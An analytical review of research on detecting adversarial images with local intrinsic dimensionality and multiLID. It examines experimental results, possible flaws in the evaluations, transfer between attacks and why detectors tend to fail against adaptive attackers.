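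Keeping the distances separate preserves detail about individual ranks but loses some of the noise reduction that averaging provides. On ideal data with k = 20, the relative error is about 36% for the first entry and about 32% for the tenth, compared with roughly 22% for the average of all twenty.

Lorenz and colleagues plotted the profiles of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and 100 images attacked with FGSM. The entries for the nearest neighbours were markedly higher for the clean images, meaning those neighbours were closer relative to the farthest one. They also describe several characteristic profiles that would average out to very similar LID scores. The first observation is weaker support for separating the distances than the second, because a lower dimension alone would raise every entry, and the nearest ones most.

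### The layers and the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues made two other changes. They argue that the choice of layers strongly affects how informative the distances are. In their wide residual networks, they used the output of the last ReLU in each residual block, the repeated unit that makes up these networks. This gave 13 layers for the CIFAR networks and 17 for the larger ImageNet network. In VGG-16, they used all 13 activation layers.

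With k = 20, 13 layers give 260 features per image, compared with 13 for the LID method. The last entry at every layer is always zero, so only 247 features can vary. The same calculation gives 340 features for the ImageNet network.

The third change was to replace logistic regression with a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Each tree applies a series of thresholds to individual features, so a forest can learn that both very high and very low values of a feature are suspicious, or that a value matters only when another feature is also unusual. Logistic regression can't learn either pattern because it gives each feature a single weight. The mixed-confidence results of Lu and colleagues suggested that the LID detector needed this flexibility.

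### The experiments

Lorenz and colleagues tested five classifiers: a wide residual network (WRN 28-10) and a VGG-16 on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a larger wide residual network (WRN 50-2) on ImageNet. The wide networks had clean accuracies of 96% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet. They report VGG-16 accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100, which is odd because CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset.

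They used six attacks. FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. DeepFool ran for up to 20 iterations, and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner ran for up to 1,000. The paper doesn't give the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence κ, a setting that had badly affected the LID detector's performance.

Each combination of attack and classifier had its own detector, trained on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images and tested on 400 more, half of them attacked. The evaluation was repeated three times with different random test images. All the attacks were oblivious.

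Unlike Ma and colleagues, they didn't include noisy images among the negatives, so a detector that flags any small change to the pixels could get a perfect score.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 with the wide residual network. It includes the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are adversarial with the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. An F1 of 100 means the detector made no errors of either kind. All three detectors used the same 13 layers.

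| Attack | LID, logistic: AUC | F1 | Profile, logistic: AUC | F1 | Profile, forest: AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BIM | 98.2 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 98.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 99.2 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 60.7 | 56.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
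| Carlini-Wagner | 56.3 | 52.5 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The full multiLID method scored 100.0 on both measures for every attack on this network and the other four. These scores did not vary between repeats for any of the thirty combinations of network and attack.

The improvement was very uneven. For the four attacks with an L-infinity budget, the LID detector already scored at or near the maximum on this network, and on ImageNet it had an AUC of 100.0 for BIM, PGD and AutoAttack. The largest gains were for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the LID detector was not far above chance.

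Other detectors also did well in this kind of test. On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues tested one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the average for each class while allowing for their normal spread. Its AUC was between 99.3 and 99.7 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and 96.5 for Carlini-Wagner.

### Which change does the work

Lorenz and colleagues added their changes one at a time on CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network. They started from a layer setting Yang and colleagues used in 2021, which takes only the outputs of the network's three large convolutional blocks. The table gives AUC in per cent.

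| Detector | Features | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, three block outputs | 3 | 90.29 | 77.79 | 73.79 | 81.20 |
| LID, ReLU layers | 13 | 99.81 | 95.73 | 93.02 | 98.81 |
| Profile, three block outputs | 60 | 100.00 | 98.68 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Profile, ReLU layers | 260 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Profile, ReLU layers, random forest | 260 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

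Using more layers and using the profile of neighbour distances both raise AUC a great deal. The profile helps more, since its AUC with only three layers is higher than that of the LID score with thirteen. AUC is already at its maximum before the random forest is added.

Results on the harder datasets support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, replacing the LID score with the profile raised the AUC for Carlini-Wagner from 56.3 to 99.9, with the same layers and logistic regression. Replacing logistic regression with the forest added another 0.1 and removed the last few mistakes. Logistic regression on the profile had an F1 of 98.0, its lowest for any network or attack, which corresponds to about eight errors on a balanced test of 400 images.

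So a detector that uses the profile doesn't need the forest. It's less clear whether a forest would also work with plain LID scores, because the paper has no table for one trained and tested on the same attack with those scores. The closest evidence is a transfer test in its appendix. A forest trained on the LID scores of DeepFool images had an AUC of 100.0 on Carlini-Wagner images for all five classifiers, while logistic regression had 55.0 on CIFAR-100 with the wide network and 61.6 on ImageNet. If those figures are sound, the 13 averaged scores already contained enough information to rank the images perfectly, but logistic regression couldn't use it. In that case, averaging wasn't what made the original detector fail on these attacks.

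The profile also lets logistic regression use 1/LID instead of LID, since giving all twenty entries at a layer the same weight is equivalent to using their average, which is 1/LID. Taking the reciprocal compresses the long tail of high scores. For example, LID values of 30 and 71 become 0.033 and 0.014. Some of the improvement might therefore come from using the reciprocal, but Lorenz and colleagues don't report a logistic regression on 1/LID, which would have shown how much.

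The exact figures also need some caution. The LID detector with ReLU layers appears in both the step-by-step comparison and the main results for CIFAR-10, apparently with the same settings. Its AUC for PGD is 93.02 in the comparison and 99.1 in the main results, and for Carlini-Wagner it is 98.81 and 91.2. The Carlini-Wagner result varied a lot between repeats, but the PGD result didn't, so chance probably doesn't explain the PGD discrepancy. The profile's advantage on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is much too large for these discrepancies to matter.

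Lorenz and colleagues measured which features the forest relied on. With the averaged LID scores on CIFAR-10, the last layers mattered most, in line with the 2018 results, although the third layer could also be important for FGSM. They then added profile entries to a logistic regression a few at a time, in order of importance. On ImageNet, the AUC for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner peaked only with the full set of entries, which suggests that the signal from these attacks is spread thinly over many ranks and layers.

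### A neighbour that the code discards

Because the profile keeps the distance at each rank separate, it is sensitive to small differences in how a program collects the neighbours of clean and attacked images. The released code for the original detector (Ma, 2018, *lid adversarial subspace detection*) contains one such difference. For each image, it sorts the distances to the 100 clean images in the batch, discards the smallest and keeps the next k.

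For a clean image, the discarded distance is zero, because the image is itself in the batch. An attacked image is not in the batch, but its clean original is, and at early layers that original is almost certainly the nearest member. The code therefore treats both kinds of image alike at those layers. At late layers, the attack may have moved the image closer to another member. The code then discards a real neighbour, which it never does for a clean image.

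On ideal data with k = 20, losing the true nearest neighbour lowers the first profile entry by about 27% on average and raises the LID score by about 16%. The first entry normally varies by more than that, so a shift at one layer wouldn't separate the images perfectly, but a detector could combine evidence from several layers. The shift would disappear in real use, because the batch wouldn't contain the original of a newly submitted image.

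Lorenz and colleagues thank the 2018 team for releasing its code, but their paper doesn't describe how multiLID handles this step. The step also seems unlikely to explain the largest gains. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner change images very little, so each image's original should remain its nearest neighbour through more of the network than with the other attacks. Repeating the experiment with batches that exclude the originals would settle the question.

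### How many neighbours it needs

Lorenz and colleagues tested how the number of neighbours and the perturbation size affect detection, using one of the PGD variants from AutoAttack with a range of L-infinity and L2 budgets. The random forest detected the attack at every budget. Logistic regression did best at the usual budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and worse at smaller ones.

The main text concludes that k = 3 would be enough for high accuracy, but the appendix concludes from the same plots that k = 10 would be. The main text also describes the plots as comparing a forest with logistic regression, while the appendix describes them as comparing multiLID with LID. The paper doesn't reconcile these differences.

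Whether k = 3 or k = 10 is enough affects the explanation of why multiLID works. With k = 3, the last entry is zero, which leaves only two informative numbers per layer. If two are enough, the detector's success can't depend on tracking growth over twenty ranks, and the useful information must lie among the very nearest images. With k = 10, the multi-scale explanation is more plausible. However, either value comes from a single attack that the LID score already detected well. It may be too small for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, where logistic regression did best with every available feature.

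In *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023) later applied multiLID to a different problem, distinguishing real photographs from images made by diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. They used ten neighbours at each of eight layers and again trained a random forest on the resulting 80 features. On pictures of bedrooms, the detector's accuracy rounded to 1.00 for each of seven generators, but a detector trained on one generator transferred poorly to others.

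They computed the profiles with an untrained network, whose weights were random, and found no difference in accuracy with trained weights. A network that has learned no classes has no boundaries between them, so these profiles can't have worked by showing that an image lay between two classes. They must have reflected more general differences between the two collections of images. Testing an untrained network on adversarial images would also be useful, because it would show how much of multiLID's performance depends on the classifier being fooled. The 2022 paper doesn't include this test.

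## What perfect scores on fixed attacks establish

MultiLID made no errors on any of the six attacks in its main test, but Lorenz and colleagues "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". They tested each attack separately and with fixed settings, as earlier researchers had done. They add that anyone deploying the detector would first have to test it against attackers who disguise their images.

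Ma's released code for the 2018 detector tests a narrow range of attacks. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and BIM always change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The Carlini-Wagner attack always uses a confidence κ of zero, and the program saves one file of attacked images for each attack. A detector trained on part of one file can score perfectly on the rest by recognising one attack at one strength.

### Why AutoAttack is easy to detect

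In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), three of whom also worked on multiLID, tried a detector based on the Fourier transform rather than on dimension. The transform breaks an image into waves of different frequencies, and the detector records how strong each wave is. One version analyses only the pixels, while the white-box version applies the same transform to the classifier's activations. In both, a logistic regression or a random forest learns to tell clean images from attacked ones.

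To score the attacks, they calculate the success rate under detection, which is the share of all images on which an attack fools the classifier and also gets past the detector:

success under detection = (success without a detector) × (share of adversarial images the detector misses)

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the white-box version with a random forest. They don't list false-positive rates, but these follow from their F1 scores if the test used 300 attacked and 300 clean images. That split fits the published percentages exactly.

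| Attack | Success without detector (%) | Success under detection (%) | Detection rate (%) | Implied false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 4 |
| BIM | 99.37 | 0.67 | 99.3 | 7 |
| PGD | 99.27 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 9 |
| AutoAttack | 100.0 | 0.33 | 99.7 | 6 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 | 47.00 | 53.0 | 50 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.0 | 40.67 | 59.3 | 58 |

The detector missed one AutoAttack image in 300. Against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner it did no better than guessing, since it flagged clean images about as often as attacked ones. Success under detection doesn't count false positives, so the 47.00% and 40.67% mostly reflect how often the detector labeled images "clean", whether or not they had been attacked. On CIFAR-100, for example, Carlini-Wagner's success under detection was only 10.33% against the pixel-only version because that version flagged about 90% of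 images, attacked and clean alike.

On CIFAR-10, the pixel-only version with a random forest detected every AutoAttack image. It doesn't use the classifier, so it can't be measuring the dimension of the activations. AutoAttack leaves obvious traces in the pixels, so a perfect score against it is weak evidence that neighbour distances reveal something special about adversarial images.

The AutoAttack results also add little to the PGD results. Ordinary PGD already fools this classifier more than 99% of the time, so AutoAttack's first stage, a version of PGD, probably produces nearly all of the adversarial images. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) ran the four stages separately on CIFAR-10. With logistic regression, the white-box Fourier detector had F1 scores of 96 and 93 on the two versions of PGD and 75 on Square Attack,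 but only 55 on FAB. FAB keeps the change to the image small, as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner do. When the network is undefended, however, almost no images are left for FAB in AutoAttack's standard mode.

AutoAttack also becomes harder to detect with a smaller budget. These results are again for the white-box version with a random forest on CIFAR-10.

| L-infinity budget | Success without detector (%) | Success under detection (%) | Detection rate (%) | Implied false-positive rate (%) |
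|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100.0 | 0.33 | 99.7 | 6 |
| 4/255 | 100.0 | 2.67 | 97.3 | 22 |
| 2/255 | 94.41 | 15.11 | 84.0 | 29 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 18.79 | 66.7 | 46 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14 | 11.80 | 49.0 | 47 |

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because even a simple detector would stop nearly all of its images in practice. They also found that FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect as image resolution rose, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stayed equally hard to detect. Higher resolution may be why the original LID detector had an AUC of 100.0 for PGD on ImageNet, even though its reference batches rarely contained another image of the same class.

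The argument is convincing about AutoAttack's images but less so about the budget. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can choose to change an image by only 1/255. AutoAttack is easy to catch because it uses the budget and isn't designed to avoid detection.

### The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results

MultiLID's perfect scores on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are harder to dismiss because the Fourier detector performed at chance on these attacks, and the original LID detector did little better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

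It isn't clear how hard these attacks are to detect, though, because the same research group has published conflicting results. In the multiLID paper, Lorenz and colleagues report an AUC of 96.89 for a white-box Fourier detector on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10. In the benchmark paper, a similar detector does no better than chance on the same attack, dataset and type of network.

Their results for the original LID detector differ as much. In the 2021 paper, Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores of 53 and 47 for LID on AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, no better than chance. The multiLID paper reports an F1 of 89.4 for LID on AutoAttack, again with logistic regression on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differed, with clean accuracies of 94% and 96%, and the choice of layers may have differed too. If choices like these can raise a detector's F1 from chance level to nearly 90, a perfect score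 needs to be replicated by someone who makes the choices independently.

### Whether the batch contains the original image

A detector can also score well because the experiment handles clean and attacked images differently. In the 2018 experiments, the reference batch contained the clean original of each attacked image, which a real defender would rarely have. Ma and colleagues write that a new image should be compared with a batch of training images, which would not include its original. However, they computed the features of their test images with the same steps as in training.

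If the program counted the original image as a neighbour of its adversarial version, the distance between them could reveal the attack. Suppose that at the input layer the 20th neighbour is 10 units away and the nearest other photograph is 8 away. The first entry in the neighbour-distance profile would normally be ln(10/8), or 0.22. The Carlini-Wagner attack moved CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.37 in the 2018 experiments, so with the original as the nearest neighbour the entry would be ln(10/0.37), or 3.3. Smaller changes produce a larger entry, so this error would make DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which change images only slightly, especially easy to detect. MultiLID improved most on these two attacks.

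There are reasons to doubt that this happened. The same error would lower the averaged LID score, in this example from about 9 to below 4. Logistic regression could easily learn such a difference, yet the LID detector was close to chance on these attacks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If Lorenz and colleagues used the same neighbour search for both methods, they can't have counted the original this way. Their plot of FGSM profiles also points against it, since the entries for the nearest neighbours were higher for clean images than for attacked ones. However, they don't state which layer the plot shows, and the original might no longer be close at a late layer.

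The 2018 code avoids this error by discarding each image's smallest distance, but this treats clean and attacked images equally only if the batch contains the originals. If the batch lacked them, discarding the smallest distance would remove a real neighbour from every attacked image and from no clean one. The shift in the profile described earlier would then appear at every layer instead of only the late ones.

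The multiLID paper leaves this step out, so the question remains open, but a simple control would catch any error of this sort. Researchers could run the whole experiment with an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, labelling one copy of each image clean and the other attacked. The AUC should then be 50%, and anything higher would come from how the program handles the images. The noisy images that the multiLID tests left out would be a useful second control.

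### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender usually doesn't know which attack to expect. In an appendix, Lorenz and colleagues trained detectors on each of their six attacks and tested them on the other five, using the averaged LID scores and the full multiLID profiles. The table below shows their random-forest results for each network, averaged over all 30 pairs of training and test attacks. Accuracy is the share of images that the detector labels correctly. Half the images are clean and half are attacked, so guessing gives 50%.

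| Network | LID: accuracy | multiLID: accuracy | LID: AUC | multiLID: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 77 | 78 | 91 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 79 | 74 | 91 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 67 | 64 | 84 | 84 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66 | 69 | 77 | 80 |
| ImageNet, wide residual network | 61 | 62 | 75 | 74 |
| Average | 70 | 69 | 83 | 85 |

MultiLID's large advantage almost disappears when the older scores are used with the same kind of classifier. Averaged over the five networks, its accuracy is one point lower and its AUC about one point higher. The appendix describes multiLID with a random forest as significantly better at transfer, which is true compared with logistic regression but not with a random forest that uses plain LID scores.

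A detector trained on one attack works well on similar attacks but often fails on dissimilar ones. A multiLID forest trained on BIM was 90–100% accurate on PGD, and one trained on DeepFool was 89–100% accurate on Carlini-Wagner. For example, among dissimilar attacks on ImageNet, a forest trained on FGSM was 50.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner, and one trained on PGD was 50.0% accurate on DeepFool.

The 2018 results had looked more encouraging because a LID detector trained only on FGM still worked on four other attacks, but Ma and colleagues ran that test only on CIFAR-10. The multiLID forest trained on FGSM also did well on CIFAR-10, with an average AUC of 94.3 on the other attacks for the wide residual network. That average fell to 73.1 on CIFAR-100 and 55.8 on ImageNet.

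### An oddity in the transfer results

Some of the transfer results are hard to explain. The table shows how a multiLID forest trained on DeepFool performed on CIFAR-100 with the wide residual network.

| Attack in the test | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| BIM | 100.0 | 52.2 |
| PGD | 100.0 | 52.4 |
| FGSM | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| AutoAttack | 38.2 | 42.7 |

The forest ranked every PGD image above every clean one, yet its accuracy was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. It made no errors on clean images in its own DeepFool test. If it made none here either, it flagged only about 5% of the PGD images, because its threshold was far too high for this attack.

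A defender could fix that by choosing the threshold from clean images alone, for instance so that 1% of them exceed it. With an AUC of 100, that threshold would catch all the PGD images.

But the AutoAttack result suggests that the fix would not be so simple. An accuracy below 50% means the forest flagged a larger share of clean images than of attacked ones, and 42.7% means it flagged at least 15% of the clean images. The same forest must have flagged almost no clean images in the PGD test. Both sets of clean images come from CIFAR-100, so the forest should treat them alike. The attacked images shouldn't differ much either, since AutoAttack on an undefended network is mostly a version of PGD.

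One possible explanation is that the forest had trained on the clean images used in the PGD test. A random forest usually gives its training images very confident scores, so any unfamiliar image could rank above them even if its score was too low to cross the threshold. That would produce a perfect AUC with an accuracy near 50%. Logistic regression memorises much less, and with the same training attack and features its AUC was 86.8 on PGD and 67.5 on Carlini-Wagner. This is only a guess, because Lorenz and colleagues don't explain how they kept training and test images apart in the transfer experiments.

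If it is right, the AUCs of 100 in the transfer tables mean little. They include the result for a forest trained on the plain LID scores of DeepFool images, which ranked Carlini-Wagner images perfectly. That result had suggested that averaging the distances was not what limited the original detector.

This objection applies less to the main results, because Lorenz and colleagues describe a random split into training and test images. Logistic regression on the profiles was almost perfect in that test too.

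On CIFAR-100, logistic regression had an AUC of 100.0 when trained and tested on DeepFool, but only 67.5 when trained on DeepFool and tested on Carlini-Wagner, a very similar attack. Its accuracy was exactly 50.0% for most pairs of attacks on every network, which suggests a systematic problem such as features on different scales. Ma and colleagues rescaled their test data to fit the training data, but the multiLID paper doesn't mention this step.

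### Several attacks on the same image

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed scoring detectors more strictly, by the worst result for each image instead of an average over attacks.

1. Take a clean image and alter it with several attacks that share a norm and a budget.
2. Discard any altered version that doesn't fool the classifier.
3. Count the image as detected only if the detector flags every version that remains.

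The attacks differ in objective as well as method. Some raise the usual training loss (cross-entropy). Others increase the difference between the class probabilities before and after the input is changed, measured by either Kullback-Leibler divergence or Fisher-Rao distance. The rest raise Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier is least certain of its answer.

They trained a LID detector on PGD images from CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, and tested it on all of these attacks. The table shows its AUC for each goal separately.

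| Norm of the attacks | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Fisher-Rao | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 |
| L2 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 82.5 |
| L-infinity | 75.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 71.3 |

The evaluation also included an attack that rotates and shifts the image, on which LID had an AUC of 88.0. With this attack included, the average AUC for a single goal was between 77 and 83. Under the stricter rule it fell to 64.0, and a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked images also flagged 81.8% of the clean ones. The detector did better on MNIST, with an AUC of 85.4 and a false-positive rate of 41.1%.

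Other detectors were weak too. Of the five that Granese and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the best had an AUC of 71.8, and one based on kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty had 53.0.

The L1 and L2 results also support the idea that LID is good at detecting images close to a boundary between classes. In a small two-class example, Granese and colleagues found that maximising Gini impurity moved points to the region where the classifier was most uncertain, whereas maximising cross-entropy moved them well into the other class. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector detected the Gini images much better than the rest. The L-infinity results show the opposite pattern, so closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. The detector had been trained on L-infinity cross-entropy attacks, which may have helped it detect similar ones.

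This scoring rule suits an attacker who can try several versions of an image until one gets through, but it is too harsh on the detectors when the attacker has only one attempt and can't know which version will work. Some of the budgets are also very large, up to half the full pixel range, but that shouldn't have lowered the scores, because the detectors generally detected larger changes more easily.

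None of these attacks takes the detector into account, so even the stricter score comes from oblivious attacks. The study predates multiLID and doesn't include it. MultiLID might well show a similar drop, since it transferred no better than LID on average, but this would need to be tested.

### What zero errors can rule out

Even for a fixed attack, a test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If a detector misses a fraction p of adversarial images, the probability that it catches all n in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is

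p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 1.5% with 200 attacked images and about 0.75% with 400. Either could apply, because Lorenz and colleagues report 200 attacked test images, but their split of 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images would leave 400 of each for testing.

Across all 30 combinations of network and attack, the perfect scores cover at least 6,000 attacked images. That would limit the average miss rate to about 0.05% if the images were independent, but they aren't, because different attacks start from the same datasets and probably often from the same photographs. The limit also applies only to the average, so any one detector could have a higher miss rate.

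The same bounds apply to false positives, where a small rate can matter more. If a system receives a million images and 100 of them are adversarial, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 15,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The tests rule out a higher rate for clean images from the same dataset, but they don't cover images that are compressed, cropped or photographed in poor light.

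The bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. The forest trained on DeepFool made no errors on at least 200 DeepFool images from CIFAR-100, so its miss rate for that attack is probably below 1.5%, but it missed about 95% of PGD attacks on the same network.

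## What a test against an adaptive attacker would have to show

An attacker who has read about a detector can avoid the attacks it was tested on. To support a security claim, a test has to cover every attack within a stated budget. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a definition that does this. Take a clean image x and a budget ε. The classifier and its detector are robust on x if they meet two conditions:

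- They accept x and label it correctly.
- For every image within distance ε of x, they either reject it or label it correctly.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. The first condition stops a detector from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything. The second covers images that nobody has made, so an experiment can't check it fully. An experimenter can only look for images that violate it, and a weak search makes the detector look better than it is.

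The experimenter should give the attacker full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, and should count an attack as successful only if a single image fools both. Separate success rates aren't enough, because if 60% of attacked images fool the classifier and 60% get past the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. When there are several attacks, the result for each image should come from whichever attack worked best on that image. The experimenter should also fix the detector's false-positive rate in advance.

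### Why attacks with two goals often fail

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why it is hard to run such a test well. An attack on a classifier alone has to produce a wrong label and stay within the budget. The budget is easy to enforce, because the attacker can clip the image back into range after every step. A detector adds a condition that clipping can't enforce. The usual solution is to combine the two goals into one loss:

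total loss = classifier loss + λ · detector score

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector matters. The attack can keep improving on one goal after meeting it, while the other remains unmet. For example, the detector may score an image as much cleaner than necessary while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used its limited perturbation budget on something that doesn't help.

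The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and a value that works at the start of the search may not work at the end. The two gradients also often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one goal undoes progress on the other.

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) shows how much the weight can matter. The table gives the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under one version of PGD with an L1 budget (a limit on the sum of the absolute pixel changes). The setting α controls the balance between the losses, and α = 0 appears to leave the detector out of the attack.

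| L1 budget | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| 15 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| 25 | 87.1 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 67.8 | 71.1 |

At the largest budget, a small weight on evading the detector cuts the AUC from 87.1 to 54.0, close to chance. A weight a hundred times larger is much less effective, so someone who tried only α = 10 would have concluded that the detector still worked fairly well under an adaptive attack. An oblivious test can also be misleading. In the α = 0 column, the detector seems to improve as the attacker's budget grows.

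This problem may also have affected the adaptive attack on the original LID detector. Ma and colleagues multiplied the classifier loss and the LID penalty by the same constant, so searching over that constant changed the weight of both terms relative to the perturbation size, but not relative to each other. Misleading gradients are still the better-supported explanation for the attack's failure.

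### Four detectors that failed the test

Bryniarski and colleagues designed an attack that avoids perturbation waste and used it on four previously unbroken detectors, all published at leading computer-security or machine-learning conferences.

- The Honeypot defence plants hidden patterns in the classifier during training. Attacks tend to find these patterns, and the detector flags images whose activations resemble them.
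- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second neural network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image. Its designers expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved class boundaries, where the two would disagree.
- The steganalysis detector uses statistics about neighbouring pixels, as programs do when they look for messages hidden in images.

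The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that produced an image the detector accepted and the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class. The budgets are in L-infinity, and 0.031 is the usual 8/255. Where there were two versions of the attack, the last four columns give the better result. The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Designers' own tests, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
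|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 44 | 100 | 87 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 93 | 77 | 100 | 98 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | 99 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

At the usual budget and a 5% false-positive rate, every attack succeeded. Even a detector that rejected half of all clean images would have missed most of the attacks. The test was also harder for the attacker than necessary, because it required a specific wrong class, and an attack that accepts any wrong class is generally much easier.

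For comparison, Bryniarski and colleagues also ran plain FGSM, which ignores the detector, against the Honeypot defence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 6%, but the detector had an AUC of 0.994, so a test using only this kind of attack would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

The researchers who designed the Honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial images got past their detectors. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector and replaced its final classifier, which was hard to differentiate, with a small neural network. They showed that the pixel statistics are easy to imitate, but did not quite show that the original system fails. They also warn against applying their attack blindly, since a good adaptive test has to fit the particular defence.

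### Whether multiLID would pass

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of multiLID, so any estimate of its robustness to adaptive attacks has to come from how it works and how similar detectors have done.

MultiLID makes it harder for an attacker to imitate a clean image's detector features. On the CIFAR networks, the attacker had to match 13 numbers to reproduce the image's LID scores, but would have to match 247 to reproduce its neighbour-distance profiles. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, which is enough in principle, but the perturbation budget limits how far each value can move.

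The attacker's image only needs a profile within the range that the detector accepts. That range must be wide enough to include clean images, whose profiles differ from one image to another and shift from one random batch to the next. The range could still be hard to reach if the detector relies on relationships between entries at different layers. MultiLID's near-perfect results on fixed attacks suggest that it finds such relationships, but those found in images that DeepFool produces may not appear in images from an attack designed to avoid them.

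The profile is still a function of the activations, so an image whose activations match a natural image's also has that image's profile. The match doesn't have to be exact. In the earlier example with five neighbours at distances from 1.0 to 2.0, the first profile entry is 0.69. The late-layer match that Sabour and colleagues achieved with pixel changes of up to 10 out of 255 would lower it to 0.66. Sampling noise alone typically moves that entry by about a third, so the change at one layer would be almost useless for detection. At an early layer, a match as close as theirs would lower the entry to 0.30, which is much easier to detect, so the attacker should still not try to match the early layers.

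If multiLID has a real advantage over LID, it is probably in the difficult middle layers, where it has 19 numbers per layer to detect a mismatch and the 2018 detector had one. But multiLID doesn't use the pixels as a layer, so it loses one place where an adversarial image could not match another natural image.

Of the four detectors in the table, Dense Layer Analysis is the closest to multiLID, because it also trains a classifier on activations. It performed best at the smaller budget, where 17% of attacks failed at a 5% false-positive rate, but it stopped none at the larger budget. It doesn't use neighbour distances, so these results are only indirect evidence about multiLID.

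### The random forest hides the gradient

MultiLID's random forest would make a failed attack harder to interpret, because an attack that relies on the forest's gradient could fail even if the detector is easy to evade. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't move any feature across one of the trees' thresholds, so the forest's output stays the same and its gradient is zero. At a threshold, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. The gradient therefore gives no information about how to change the image to evade the detector.

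The forest has shattered gradients, so the failure of a gradient-based attack would be weak evidence that no evading images exist. Rounding in the steganalysis detector's statistics created a similar obstacle, and a smooth approximation was enough to get past it. An attack that matches natural activations doesn't need the forest's gradient.

Logistic regression on the same profiles is also a natural control for MultiLID, since it was almost as accurate as the forest on fixed attacks and its output changes smoothly with the features. An experimenter could attack that version first. If the attack succeeded but attacks on the forest failed, the next step would be to test the forest on the images that fooled the logistic regression. If those images also fooled the forest, that would show the forest had only made the weakness harder to find.

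MultiLID would probably fail an adaptive test with a perturbation budget of 8/255 if it protected an ordinarily trained classifier. The argument for this is weaker at much smaller budgets, or for a classifier whose activations are hard to change.

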